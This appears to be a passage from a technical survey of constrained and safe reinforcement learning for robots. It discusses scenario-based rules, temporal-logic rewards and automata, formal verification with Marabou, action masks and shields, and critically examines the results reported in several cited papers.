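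Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, replaced the penalty with a cost:

$$c_k(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if rule } k \text{ blocks the action} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sum over an episode is the number of times the agent broke rule k. Each rule gets its own budget, and the Lagrangian method from the previous section adjusts the penalty.

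### Three rules for a Turtlebot

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without a map. Its network receives seven laser measurements of the distance to the nearest obstacle, along with the distance and direction of the target. The robot can move forward or turn 30° left or right. The reward is three times the distance gained towards the target, minus 0.001 per step, with a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

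Agents trained on this reward usually arrived, but they wasted time and energy. They turned back and forth on the spot, turned the long way round, or turned away when the target lay straight ahead and the path was clear. Corsi and colleagues wrote one scenario against each habit. In plain pseudocode, the program they print for the first rule, together with the cost count, works like this:

```
blocked = empty list
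repeat for every action the robot takes:
    if the action is in blocked:  cost = cost + 1
    if the action is FORWARD:     empty the blocked list
    if the action is LEFT:        add RIGHT to blocked
    if the action is RIGHT:       add LEFT to blocked
```

Five actions show the rule at work:

| Step | Action | Turns on the blocked list | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | none | 0 |
| 2 | Right | right | 1 |
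| 3 | Right | right, left | 1 |
| 4 | Forward | right, left | 0 |
| 5 | Right | none | 0 |

The cost at step 3 is surprising because two right turns in a row are not back-and-forth turning. At step 2 the program adds "left" to the list without removing "right", so after one violation every turn counts as a violation until the robot moves forward. *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper, has a diagram of the same rule that never blocks both turns at once.

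The other programs contain similar slips. The rule against turns over 180° should block the seventh consecutive turn of 30°, but the printed code first blocks the ninth, after 240°. According to the text, the Aurora code should block the third consecutive increase, but it blocks the fourth. In the caption to the back-and-forth program, a left turn blocks further left turns, but in the code it blocks right turns.

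These slips may have made little difference to the trained agents, but they matter for the claim that such rules are easy to understand. Specialists wrote each program in only about 20 lines, yet its behavior differs from its name or description. An agent could pass verification against any of these programs and still not behave as the rule's name implies.

### Changes to the Lagrangian method

With the standard Lagrangian updates, training tended to reduce the costs and neglect the task. Corsi and colleagues made three main changes:

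- *A reward multiplier.* They multiply the return by a weight α, which must be at least as large as all the cost multipliers together.
- *Bounded multipliers.* All the weights, including α, add up to 1, so the cost multipliers can never total more than ½.
- *A delayed start.* The cost multipliers start at zero and begin to change only once the agent has reached its target in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes. They then change at a tenth of the policy's learning rate.

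The bounds protect the task but limit how strictly training can enforce a rule. Since α is at least ½ and no cost multiplier exceeds ½, the penalty for a violation can never exceed one unit of reward. The delivery robot needed a penalty of 4 per crossing. With both weights at ½, its short trip would be worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and its long trip 3, so it would cross the staff area on every trip, whatever the budget. The Turtlebot probably avoids this problem because pointless turns gain it almost nothing, so a small penalty is enough to discourage them. Roy and colleagues also make their weights add up to 1, but they set no such limit and instead protect the task with a success constraint.

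### Results in simulation

Corsi and colleagues trained agents from more than 100 random seeds per method. Ordinary PPO agents levelled off at a success rate of about 87%, and agents trained with all three rules at about 95%. Per episode, the ordinary agents turned back and forth about 13 times, made about 3 turns over 180° and turned about 17 times when the way was clear. With the rules, all three behaviours almost disappeared. A physical Turtlebot behaved much as the simulated one had.

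The gain in success is less certain than the drop in unwanted turns. Elsewhere in the paper, Corsi and colleagues report a success rate of about 95% for agents trained on the reward alone, the same as with the rules. That figure may describe the better runs and 87% the average, but they do not explain the difference. The results do support the more modest claim that these rules did not make the robot worse at its task. (A later section discusses why constraints can raise success.)

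The alternatives did less well. Standard PPO-Lagrangian reduced violations but did not reach a high success rate. In the 2025 version, a fixed penalty of 0.1 per violation kept success high but left many violations, while a penalty of 1.0 removed violations but lowered success. Corsi and colleagues tested their changes together, so we cannot tell from these comparisons which change matters most.

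### Formal verification of the trained networks

Simulation tests only the situations that arise in it, so Corsi and colleagues also used Marabou, a program that checks neural networks mathematically. The user specifies a range of inputs and a forbidden behaviour, and Marabou searches that range for an input that causes the behaviour. It finds one, proves that none exists, or reaches the time limit without an answer. The limit in this study was 36 hours.

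They checked 60 ordinary and 60 constrained networks, all with success rates of at least 85%:

| Rule | Training | Broke the rule | Proved compliant | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turning | Reward only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No turn over 180° | Reward only | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Reward only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
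| | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Training with the rules clearly changed the networks. For each rule, Marabou proved that at least 34 of the 60 constrained networks complied and that none of the ordinary ones did. But the paper's introduction promises policies that "strictly adhere" to the user's constraints, and 22 of the constrained networks broke the first rule. Depending on how the three compliant groups overlap, anywhere from 0 to 34 networks could have complied with all three rules.

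According to the paper's limitations section, the method does not fully guarantee safety. In the 2025 version, Corsi and colleagues call a cost of exactly zero "almost impossible" to achieve and treat the threshold as a budget. The constraints are therefore soft, although the scenarios that express them look like absolute prohibitions.

The 22 failures are consistent with the robot almost never turning back and forth in simulation, because a single sensor reading is enough to fail a network, even if the robot hardly ever meets it. The table therefore doesn't show how often a network breaks a rule. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) instead estimates the extent of violations from sampled inputs, for simpler rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". With only 100 samples, the estimates differed from the formally computed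 values by 0.69% on average. Sampling is fast, but it cannot prove that violations never occur.

### A rule about the past and a network without memory

The first rule depends on the robot's previous action, which is not among the network's nine inputs. A right turn has a cost of 1 if the robot has just turned left and 0 if it has just moved forward, but if the sensor readings are identical, the network receives the same inputs in both cases. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that rules spanning several steps can break the Markov property, and leave the problem to future work.

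A network without memory can still obey the rule if its left turns never lead to readings at which it turns right. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) shows how to check this on the same kind of robot. Neighbouring sensors point 30° apart and each turn is 30°, so after a turn six of the seven distance readings reappear, shifted by one place. The verifier can therefore examine two consecutive decisions together and search for a left turn followed by a right turn. This assumes that nothing else moves between the two decisions, so the proof would not cover a person walking past. The paper leaves moving objects to future work.

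The missing input may explain some of the 22 failures, but the other rules do not fit that explanation well. Marabou found no constrained network that broke the rule against turns over 180°, although that rule requires a longer memory. Nine networks broke the rule against turning when the way is clear, which requires no memory. Researchers could settle the question by adding the previous action to the inputs and retraining.

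Amir and colleagues use verification to choose among trained networks. They trained 780 networks without rules, all with success rates of at least 96%, and checked each for three kinds of collision and three kinds of endless turning. Only two passed every check. A user who needs one reliable robot can accept a training method that sometimes fails, as long as enough networks pass and the verifier can identify them. For that user, 38 compliant networks out of 60 is a useful result, though it falls short of strict adherence.

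### Rules extracted from labelled mistakes

Writing a scenario requires somebody who can say exactly what is wrong with the agent's behaviour. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, start from examples instead:

1. Record the states that a trained agent meets and the actions it takes.
2. Label each pair of state and action as desirable or undesirable.
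3. Fit a decision tree, a chain of yes/no questions that ends in one of the two labels. The engineer chooses what the questions may refer to, such as the average of several neighbouring readings.
4. Read the tree to find out what the mistakes have in common, and correct it if necessary.
5. Train the agent again and reduce its reward whenever the tree classifies an action as undesirable.

The method reduces a reward by scaling it. With a factor of 0.1, a reward of 10 becomes 1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. A reward of exactly zero stays zero, so a mistake that earns it goes unpunished. The engineer tries several factors and keeps the best agent, so the method again relies on fixed weights, which budgets were meant to replace.

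Carmel and Katz tried it on Aurora, on traffic lights at a simulated junction and on the video game Snake. Aurora's mistake was slowing down on a nearly perfect network. The traffic light controller gave a green light to empty lanes while others were jammed, and the Snake agent turned away from an apple for no reason.

| Task | Reduction in mistakes | Effect on reward | Extra training time | Depth of tree |
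|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | about 60% | none or a gain | up to 38% | 9 |
| Traffic lights | about 89% | gain | about 11% | 10 |
| Snake | about 93% | about 1.5% lower | about 1% | 8 |

They also argue that engineers can use the trees to understand the mistakes. In the Aurora tree, for example, an action is undesirable if it lowers the sending rate while several recent network readings are below about 1.2. But Carmel and Katz had produced the labels by searching for cases in which all ten readings were below 1.2, so the tree recovered a rule they already knew. This shows that the fitting works, but not whether a tree can reveal a cause that engineers don't already know, which would make the method valuable.

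A tree's readability also depended on the questions allowed in it. With questions designed for Snake, the traffic tree grew from 10 levels to 20, and Carmel and Katz found it harder to interpret. Even with suitable questions, they read only the top few levels at first because the full tree was too deep to follow.

They compare their trees favourably with those of VIPER, an earlier method that imitates an agent's entire policy with a decision tree. For the traffic lights, their tree had 511 nodes and VIPER's had 3,139. But VIPER's tree gives the action for every state, while the smaller tree only separates mistakes from acceptable actions, so a reader cannot use it to predict which light will turn green.

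### Evidence on readability

None of these studies tested whether people could read the rules. Yerushalmi and colleagues write that their approach makes agents more transparent and explainable, and that the scenarios can document an agent's behaviour, but they measured only reward and violations. The two Turtlebot papers likewise measure only the robot and its networks. Carmel and Katz judged the readability of their trees themselves and left a double-blind trial to future work. The abstract of the conference version, *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software* (Carmel and Katz, 2024), does not mention such a trial. These papers cite studies from 2012 and 2014 for the claim that scenarios match the way people think about systems, but those studies were published before anyone had used scenarios to train these agents.

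Experts in the task are meant to write the rules, but Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that this requires prior knowledge of scenario-based programming. The manager of the delivery robot would therefore need an engineer to translate. Later work has concentrated on tools. *Exploring and Evaluating Interplays of BPpy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yaacov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) combines scenario programs in Python with deep reinforcement learning and presents a way to verify large scenario programs by analysing each module separately.

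*From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code* (2026) uses large language models to help turn an expert's knowledge into scenarios. In its example of the card game Taki, some scenarios block illegal moves, and others add strategy by blocking additional moves or changing the priority of moves. This could spare the manager from learning to program. Somebody would still have to check that the generated scenario does what the manager meant, and the mistakes in the Turtlebot and Aurora programs suggest that reading the code once is not enough.

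## Rules written in temporal logic

The rule against back-and-forth turning took about 20 lines of scenario code, and the printed program did not quite do what its name implied. Temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about order and time, can express the same rule in one line:

$$\text{always}\,(\text{left} \Rightarrow \text{next not right}) \ \text{ and } \ \text{always}\,(\text{right} \Rightarrow \text{next not left})$$

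Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, the standard version of temporal logic, in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Each formula has an exact mathematical meaning, so software can generate the component that tracks it.

### The operators

A formula starts from propositions, which are yes/no observations such as "the robot is in the staff area". Logical operators (and, or, not, implies) combine them, and temporal operators specify when they must hold. The definitions below follow *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field.

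| Operator | Symbols | English reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G, □ | true now and at every later step | always not in the staff area |
| Eventually | F, ◇ | true now or at some later step | eventually at the desk |
| Next | X, ○ | true at the very next step | next, not turning right |
| Until | U | the first part stays true until the second becomes true, which has to happen | not at the desk until the parcel is scanned |

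Operators can be nested, and the brackets then affect the meaning. "Eventually scanned and eventually at the desk" allows either order, while "eventually (scanned and eventually at the desk)" requires the robot to be at the desk at or after the time of the scan.

Linear temporal logic describes runs that never end. Truncated linear temporal logic, which researchers designed for robots, applies to runs of finite length, such as a training episode. Signal temporal logic adds time windows, so a user can require a robot to reach a desk within 60 seconds.

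### Robustness

A yes/no verdict gives a learning agent little guidance, because a near miss and a complete failure both count as "no". The truncated and signal versions therefore also give each run a number, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number shows by how much.

For a comparison such as x < 8, the robustness at one step is the margin, 8 − x. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over all the steps, since one bad step breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest, since one good step is enough.

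Take the rule "always x under 8 and eventually x under 4", and a run in which x is 7, then 5, then 3:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 5 | 3 | |
| Always x < 8: margin 8 − x | 1 | 3 | 5 | smallest: 1 |
| Eventually x < 4: margin 4 − x | −3 | −1 | 1 | largest: 1 |

The whole rule has robustness min(1, 1) = 1, so the run satisfies it with a margin of 1. If the last value had been 4.5 instead of 3, both "eventually x under 4" and the whole rule would have had robustness −0.5.

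*Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2017) proposed truncated linear temporal logic and used robustness as the reward. In simulation, agents trained on this reward learned faster and reached higher robustness than agents trained on hand-made rewards. A Baxter robot also learned to place toast. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it scored both groups of agents on robustness, which only one group had trained on.

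Robustness removes the need to choose penalty weights, but someone still has to choose sensible units for each part of a formula. If one part is measured in metres and another in degrees, taking the minimum counts one metre as equal to one degree.

The robustness of a whole run is known only when the run ends, so the agent would have to wait until then for its reward. Most researchers avoid this delay by turning the formula into an automaton.

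### An automaton as memory

Suppose the building manager now wants every parcel scanned at a security point before delivery. The robot's camera shows the same corridor before and after the scan, so a policy that sees only the current image cannot know whether to head for the scanner or the desk. The full rule is "always not in the staff area, and not at the desk until scanned, and eventually at the desk". Software can translate it into an automaton with four stages:

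| Current stage | What happens | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Not scanned | the robot reaches the scanner | Scanned |
| Not scanned | the robot reaches the desk or enters the staff area | Trap |
| Scanned | the robot reaches the desk | Done |
| Scanned | the robot enters the staff area | Trap |

In all other cases, the stage stays the same. No path leads from the trap to "Done", so a robot that enters the trap has permanently broken the rule.

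The next step is to pair the automaton's stage with the state of the environment. The robot's state is then "in the corridor, not scanned" or "in the corridor, scanned", rather than just "in the corridor". After each action, the environment moves to a new state, the automaton reads it and moves to its own next stage, and the policy receives both. With 100 positions and four stages, there are 400 pairs. This combination, called the product of the automaton and the environment, restores the Markov property because the stage records everything about the past that the rule depends on. The survey describes the addition as a minimal "memory".

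An automaton can track actions in the same way. For the Turtlebot's rule against back-and-forth turning, three stages besides the trap are enough. They record whether the last action was a left turn, a right turn or neither. Adding the current stage to the network's inputs would supply the information missing in the experiments by Corsi and colleagues. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a 2021 paper by Eleanor Quint and colleagues, lowers the reward when the automaton makes an unsafe transition.

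Some rules have no final stage, such as one that requires a robot to keep visiting two offices for as long as it operates. For such rules, researchers use Büchi automata, which accept a run if it returns to a marked stage infinitely often.

### Rewards from transitions and violations from trap states

The conditions on an automaton's transitions can supply the reward. In *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019), the user writes only the formula, and the reward at each step is the robustness of the condition for leaving the current stage. Suppose the scanner works from within a metre. A robot five metres away gets a reward of 1 − 5 = −4, and a robot four metres away gets −3, so each step towards the scanner raises the reward. After the scan, the stage changes and the reward depends on the distance to the desk instead.

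Li and Belta also separate a rule that the agent has not satisfied from one that it has violated. A robot halfway to the desk has not yet satisfied "eventually at the desk", but it still can. A robot in a trap state never can. To discourage violations, they extend the reward to

$$r = \min\left(\rho_{\text{progress}},\ c\,\rho_{\text{safe}}\right),$$

where $\rho_{\text{progress}}$ is the robustness of moving on to the next stage, $\rho_{\text{safe}}$ is the robustness of staying out of the trap, and c is a weight.

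That weight brings back an old difficulty, because a violation may not lower the reward if the weight is too small. If a robot is half a metre inside the staff area with a progress score of −4, and c is 1, its reward is min(−4, −0.5) = −4, the same as it would earn at that distance from the scanner outside the staff area. The violation doesn't lower the reward at that step unless c is above 8. Li and Belta acknowledge that this reward does not prevent violations during learning, and that the agent has to visit trap states to learn about them. They leave prevention to control barrier functions, a kind of filter that the next section explains.

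With *reward machines*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, the designer specifies the task directly as an automaton. The designer defines its stages and the reward for each transition, for example 1 for the scan and 10 for the delivery. This gives the designer direct control over the reward, but Li and Belta object that the user has to design the machine by hand, whereas a formula can be converted into an automaton automatically.

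### Two robots make a hot dog

The best-known demonstration of these ideas is a cooking task. Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, had a Jaco robot arm prepare a hot dog and a two-armed Baxter robot serve it. In English, the cooking rule tells the arm to:

1. turn on the grill
2. pick up the sausage and place it on the grill
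3. return to its home position
4. wait five minutes
5. pick up the sausage and place it on the bun
6. apply ketchup
7. turn off the grill
8. return to its home position.

The serving rule is to serve eventually, but not until the robot detects both a hot dog and a customer.

Li and colleagues added a knowledge base of facts and general requirements, also written as formulas. For example, a gripper cannot be open and closed at once, and the robot must stay in a safe region. Software checks the task against the knowledge base before training, so a user finds out within moments if the task is impossible. The knowledge base also simplifies the automaton. For grasping an object, it removed a transition straight from the first stage to the last, because that transition would have required a gripper to be open and closed at the same moment.

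The resulting automata had 22 nodes and 43 edges for cooking, and 8 nodes and 22 edges for serving. Cooking has more steps, but they form a nearly straight line, while serving branches more because it depends on conditions.

Some conditions are outside a robot's control. Baxter, for example, cannot make a customer appear, so rewarding it for progress towards that event would be meaningless. Li and colleagues therefore mark each proposition as something the robot can or cannot influence. When the next transition depends only on propositions the robot cannot influence, the reward favours keeping still.

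They trained both policies with PPO in simulation, for six hours on cooking and three on serving, and then ran them on the real robots. The policies control the path of the robot's hand while other software controls the joints, which made it easier to move from simulation to the real robots.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, they compared four setups with equal training time:

- the automaton's reward alone
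- the reward with control barrier functions
- the reward with the knowledge base
- the reward with both additions.

They also trained two kinds of imitation learner on 200 demonstrations per robot, which a person gave by remote control. *Behaviour cloning* copies the demonstrated actions directly. *Generative adversarial imitation learning* trains a policy until a second network often fails to distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. They tested each finished policy in 30 trials of up to 400 steps, with the plates and ketchup in random positions. A trial counted as a success if its robustness was above zero.

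The paper shows the success rates as bar charts and compares them in words:

| Training method | Cooking | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton's reward alone | baseline | baseline |
| With control barrier functions | noticeably better than baseline | noticeably better than baseline |
| With the knowledge base | somewhat better than baseline | clearly better than baseline |
| With both | best | best |
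| Behaviour cloning | failed | failed |
| Adversarial imitation | failed | slightly better than behaviour cloning |

The ranking of the combined method comes from Sheeley, in *Robot Reinforcement*, Boston University's account of the study. Li and colleagues suggest that the barrier functions helped because the agent no longer had to learn what to avoid and its episodes no longer ended early after a violation. The knowledge base helped more with serving, where there were more impossible branches to remove from the automaton.

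The failure of the two imitation methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both ran with default settings. The adversarial learner's movements resembled the demonstrations but were not accurate enough to bring the robustness above zero. Tuning the methods or giving them more demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. The 30 trials measure how reliably a trained policy works, but not how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

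### Examining training stage by stage

Li and colleagues also used the automaton to monitor training stage by stage. At regular intervals during training, they set the automaton to one of its stages and ran the latest policy for 100 steps on Baxter or 200 on Jaco. They did this 30 times per stage and recorded how often the policy moved on to the next stage and how long it took.

Jaco learned to return to the home position most easily, followed by picking up and placing objects. The grill switch took longer because its reward comes only when the switch flips, so the agent had to find it by chance, whereas the reward for moving the hand rises steadily as the hand moves in the right direction. The agent improved quickly after that because the grill never moves. Applying ketchup took the longest to learn and ended with a lower success rate than the other stages, which Li and colleagues attribute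 to the large changes in the hand's position and angle.

An overall success rate would not have shown which stage to improve. Even if each of the seven learned stages (the waiting stage needs no learning) succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole recipe would succeed only about 70% of the time. An engineer who knows that the ketchup stage is the weak point can start more training episodes there.

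The automaton improves understanding only for the engineer running the training, and it explains the order of the stages but not the arm's movements within them. A neural network with four hidden layers still determines those movements, such as the path the arm takes to the ketchup.

### How close the language is to English

Li and colleagues describe their language as "very similar to plain English" and therefore easy to interpret from the start, but they did not test this on anyone. Most readers of the paper see the rules in the researchers' English versions, while the full formulas are in the supplementary materials.

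The formulas in the main text suggest some caution. One example is supposed to require that x always stays below 8, drops below 4 at some point and rises above 6 after that. The printed formula is

$$G(x<8) \wedge F(x<4) \wedge XF(x>6).$$

The run 7, 7, 3 satisfies it, although x never rises above 6 after dropping below 4. To enforce that order, the last part has to go inside the brackets of the second: $F(x<4 \wedge XF(x>6))$.

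The 2026 survey contains a similar slip in an example about a robot that must keep out of an office building's conference room whenever the room is busy. The formula given is $\Box C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C$. By the usual convention, $\Box$ ("always") applies only to the proposition right after it, so the formula means that if the room is busy forever, the robot is not in it now. If the room is free even once, the robot may enter it at any time. The intended rule needs brackets and should be written $\Box (C_{\text{busy}} \Rightarrow \neg C)$.

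Neither slip affects an experiment, and both are easy to correct. But specialists wrote these formulas as illustrations, and both formulas look so much like the English sentences that the difference in meaning is easy to miss. A non-expert checking a formula from left to right could easily approve the wrong rule. A later section covers experiments on whether people can check such formulas.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

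The hot dog method relies on a model of how the robot's hand moves, which its barrier functions need, and on conditions that produce a useful reward at every step. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, remove the need for a model and work with a reward that the agent receives only near the final goal. Their method has five parts:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton.
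2. For each stage, the program reads off a safety condition, by negating the conditions that lead into a trap, and a list of places that would let the agent move on.
3. The agent observes the environment, the current stage and that list of places.
4. When the agent fails to reach its goal, training also stores the attempt as a successful trip to wherever it ended up. This technique, hindsight experience replay, lets the agent learn from failures.
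5. One network estimates the future return of each action, and another estimates the lowest safety margin that will follow it. The agent picks the action with the highest return among those whose estimated margin is above zero.

The last part replaces the cost budget. An agent with a budget has to predict how many violations lie ahead, while this agent only has to predict whether there will be one. The formal requirement is

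$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_t c(s_t, a_t)\right] > 0,$$

where c is the safety margin at one step, and negative values are violations.

This requirement is still an average over runs, although it looks stricter than a budget. Suppose that, because of chance events in the environment, the lowest margin is 1 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth. The average is 0.8, so the policy meets the requirement even though it breaks the rule in a tenth of its runs. The proof that the method converges to the best policy also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, which the robots in the experiments do not have.

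Manganaris and colleagues tested it on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant", and compared it with two other methods. The first was a reward machine that ends the episode at a violation. The second, the logical options framework, learns a separate policy for each goal, with a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step, and plans when to use each policy. The table gives average success rates (%) for the point mass, quadcopter and ant, in that order.

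| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical options | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1, then goal 2 | 83.8, 100, 98.8 | 98.8, 98.8, 91.2 | 0, 0, 1.2 |
| Both goals in any order | 98.8, 92.5, 98.8 | 100, 92.5, 76.2 | 61.3, 0, 2.5 |
| One goal, always avoiding a region | 100, 95, 85 | 0, 15, 8.8 | 3.8, 2.5, 3.8 |
| Avoiding a region until goal 1, then goal 2 | 60, 97.5, 87.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
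| Circling between two goals, always avoiding a region | 62.5, 82.5, 77.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Logical options did about as well as the new method when there was no region to avoid, but both comparison methods almost always failed when there was one. Penalties and ending episodes early were evidently not enough to teach these agents to stay out of a forbidden area, even in an open space with a single obstacle.

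Manganaris and colleagues call their agents consistently safe, but the success rates do not quite support this. The 60% success rate for the point mass is the average of five training runs, with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points. Those numbers are possible only if three runs succeeded in every test episode and two in none. A user who trained a single agent on that task could have ended up with one that never followed the rule.

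When Manganaris and colleagues removed hindsight experience replay from the method, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When they instead replaced the lowest margin with the usual sum of costs, success on the tasks with a region to avoid fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four budgets. They did not compare the method with PPO-Lagrangian or similar algorithms, arguing that these need substantial changes to handle rules that vary over time.

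They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points in a storage cabinet in order without touching the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and they then used it on a real arm in a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly.

The second part of the method might help people as well as agents. The program always has a short list of where the agent should go next and what it must avoid until then, which could be displayed to a bystander. Manganaris and colleagues use this list to train and guide the agent, but do not report showing it to people.

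### How fast automata grow

A short formula can produce a very large automaton. If a robot has to visit ten rooms in a fixed order, the automaton needs 11 stages, one for each number of rooms visited, from zero to ten. If the order is free, the formula is still short ("eventually room 1 and eventually room 2" and so on), but the automaton has to track which rooms the robot has visited. Each room doubles the number of combinations, so ten rooms need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 stages. In a building with 100 positions, the product has 102,400 states. Other formulas are worse, because the size of a deterministic automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

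A diagram with 1,024 stages is too large for a person to survey, even though the ten-room formula can be read at a glance, and examining the training stage by stage becomes impractical. Li and colleagues warn that a larger automaton also makes the reward more complex and can hinder the agent's learning. They suggest using several small automata instead. Ten two-stage automata, one per room, track the same information, and a person can read each of them separately. The number of combinations stays the same, but the network receives ten simple inputs.

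According to the survey, Kishor Jothimurugan and colleagues train a separate policy for each transition in the automaton and then search the automaton for the best path. Manganaris and colleagues object that this can require many policies, especially when the safety rules change during the task. Their method trains a single policy for all the goals in a formula, but it accepts only formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can represent.

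The survey cites a 2022 result by Cambridge Yang and colleagues about rules that cover endless runs. For all but the simplest formulas of linear temporal logic, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed number of trials, whichever automaton it uses. For example, a robot that enters the staff area once in a million steps will almost certainly break the rule "always not in the staff area" if it runs for ever, yet it could pass thousands of trials without a mistake. Researchers can avoid this problem by limiting the length of a run, as truncated temporal logic does, or by giving less weight to the distant future.

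Most of these methods also treat the formula as the whole task, but a user's constraint usually accompanies some other goal. The survey gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station and, with no other reward, does best by staying there forever. The survey calls for more work on combining formulas with ordinary rewards and suggests extending the constrained Markov decision process so that its limits can apply to robustness.

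## Filters that correct forbidden actions

Budgets and automaton rewards only change what an agent learns, so the trained agent can still break a rule. A filter checks each action before the agent carries it out, and removes or replaces any that would break a rule. This can turn the rule into a hard constraint, as long as the filter's information about the environment is correct. The simplest filter, an action mask, removes forbidden actions from the agent's list of choices. Shields also calculate what could happen several steps later, and control barrier functions serve a similar purpose for continuous motion.

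### Action masks

A policy network usually gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An action mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with a huge negative number before that conversion. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally scored actions, each with a probability of 0.25. Masking the third action changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33.

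The user supplies a test that determines which actions are allowed in each state. If the test is correct, the agent never takes a forbidden action. But the mask doesn't protect against an action's later consequences unless the test accounts for them. If the delivery robot's test only checks whether the next step enters the staff area, the robot may reach the boundary too fast to stop.

Masks can also make learning much easier. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. Agents with a mask reached a return of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that were penalized for invalid actions reached 40 only on the smallest map, with the best of four penalty settings. On the larger maps, their return never exceeded 1. Only about two of the 576 squares on the largest map hold a unit that the agent can command, so without a mask, an untrained agent almost always picks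 an invalid square.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify another problem with training without a mask. In the survival game Craftax, the action "descend" works only on a staircase. Training discourages the action everywhere else, and the effect spreads to staircases the agent has not yet reached because the network uses the same weights for all states. The probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

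### Shields

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. The user supplies a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction, which has to cover everything the environment might do. Software then computes the shield in three steps:

1. It combines the rule's automaton with the abstraction into a game, in which the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses how to act.
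2. It finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does.
3. In each of those states, it allows only the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A mask that checked only the next second would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

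Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never breaks the rule. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, taking it could leave the agent unable to rule out a violation. Both proofs depend on the abstraction, so the tank can overflow if a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield may also discard safe actions, including the best one.

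Many environments involve chance, so that no action is perfectly safe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library for such cases. The user writes a model with probabilities, a safety property and a risk threshold, as well as a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The library computes

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s'),$$

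where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If there are none, it allows only the least risky ones.

The threshold applies to each decision, not to the whole episode. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the delivery robot passes 20 doorways, each with an independent 5% risk of a collision. If the robot could always wait safely instead of going on, the shield would allow every passage, but the chance of at least one collision would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

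In one of Pranger and Könighofer's tests, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. With a shield set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell in, while an agent without a shield kept falling in throughout training. The library automatically generates the models for its own grid worlds, but an expert in a modelling language has to write them for other environments. The method works only when the number of states is small.

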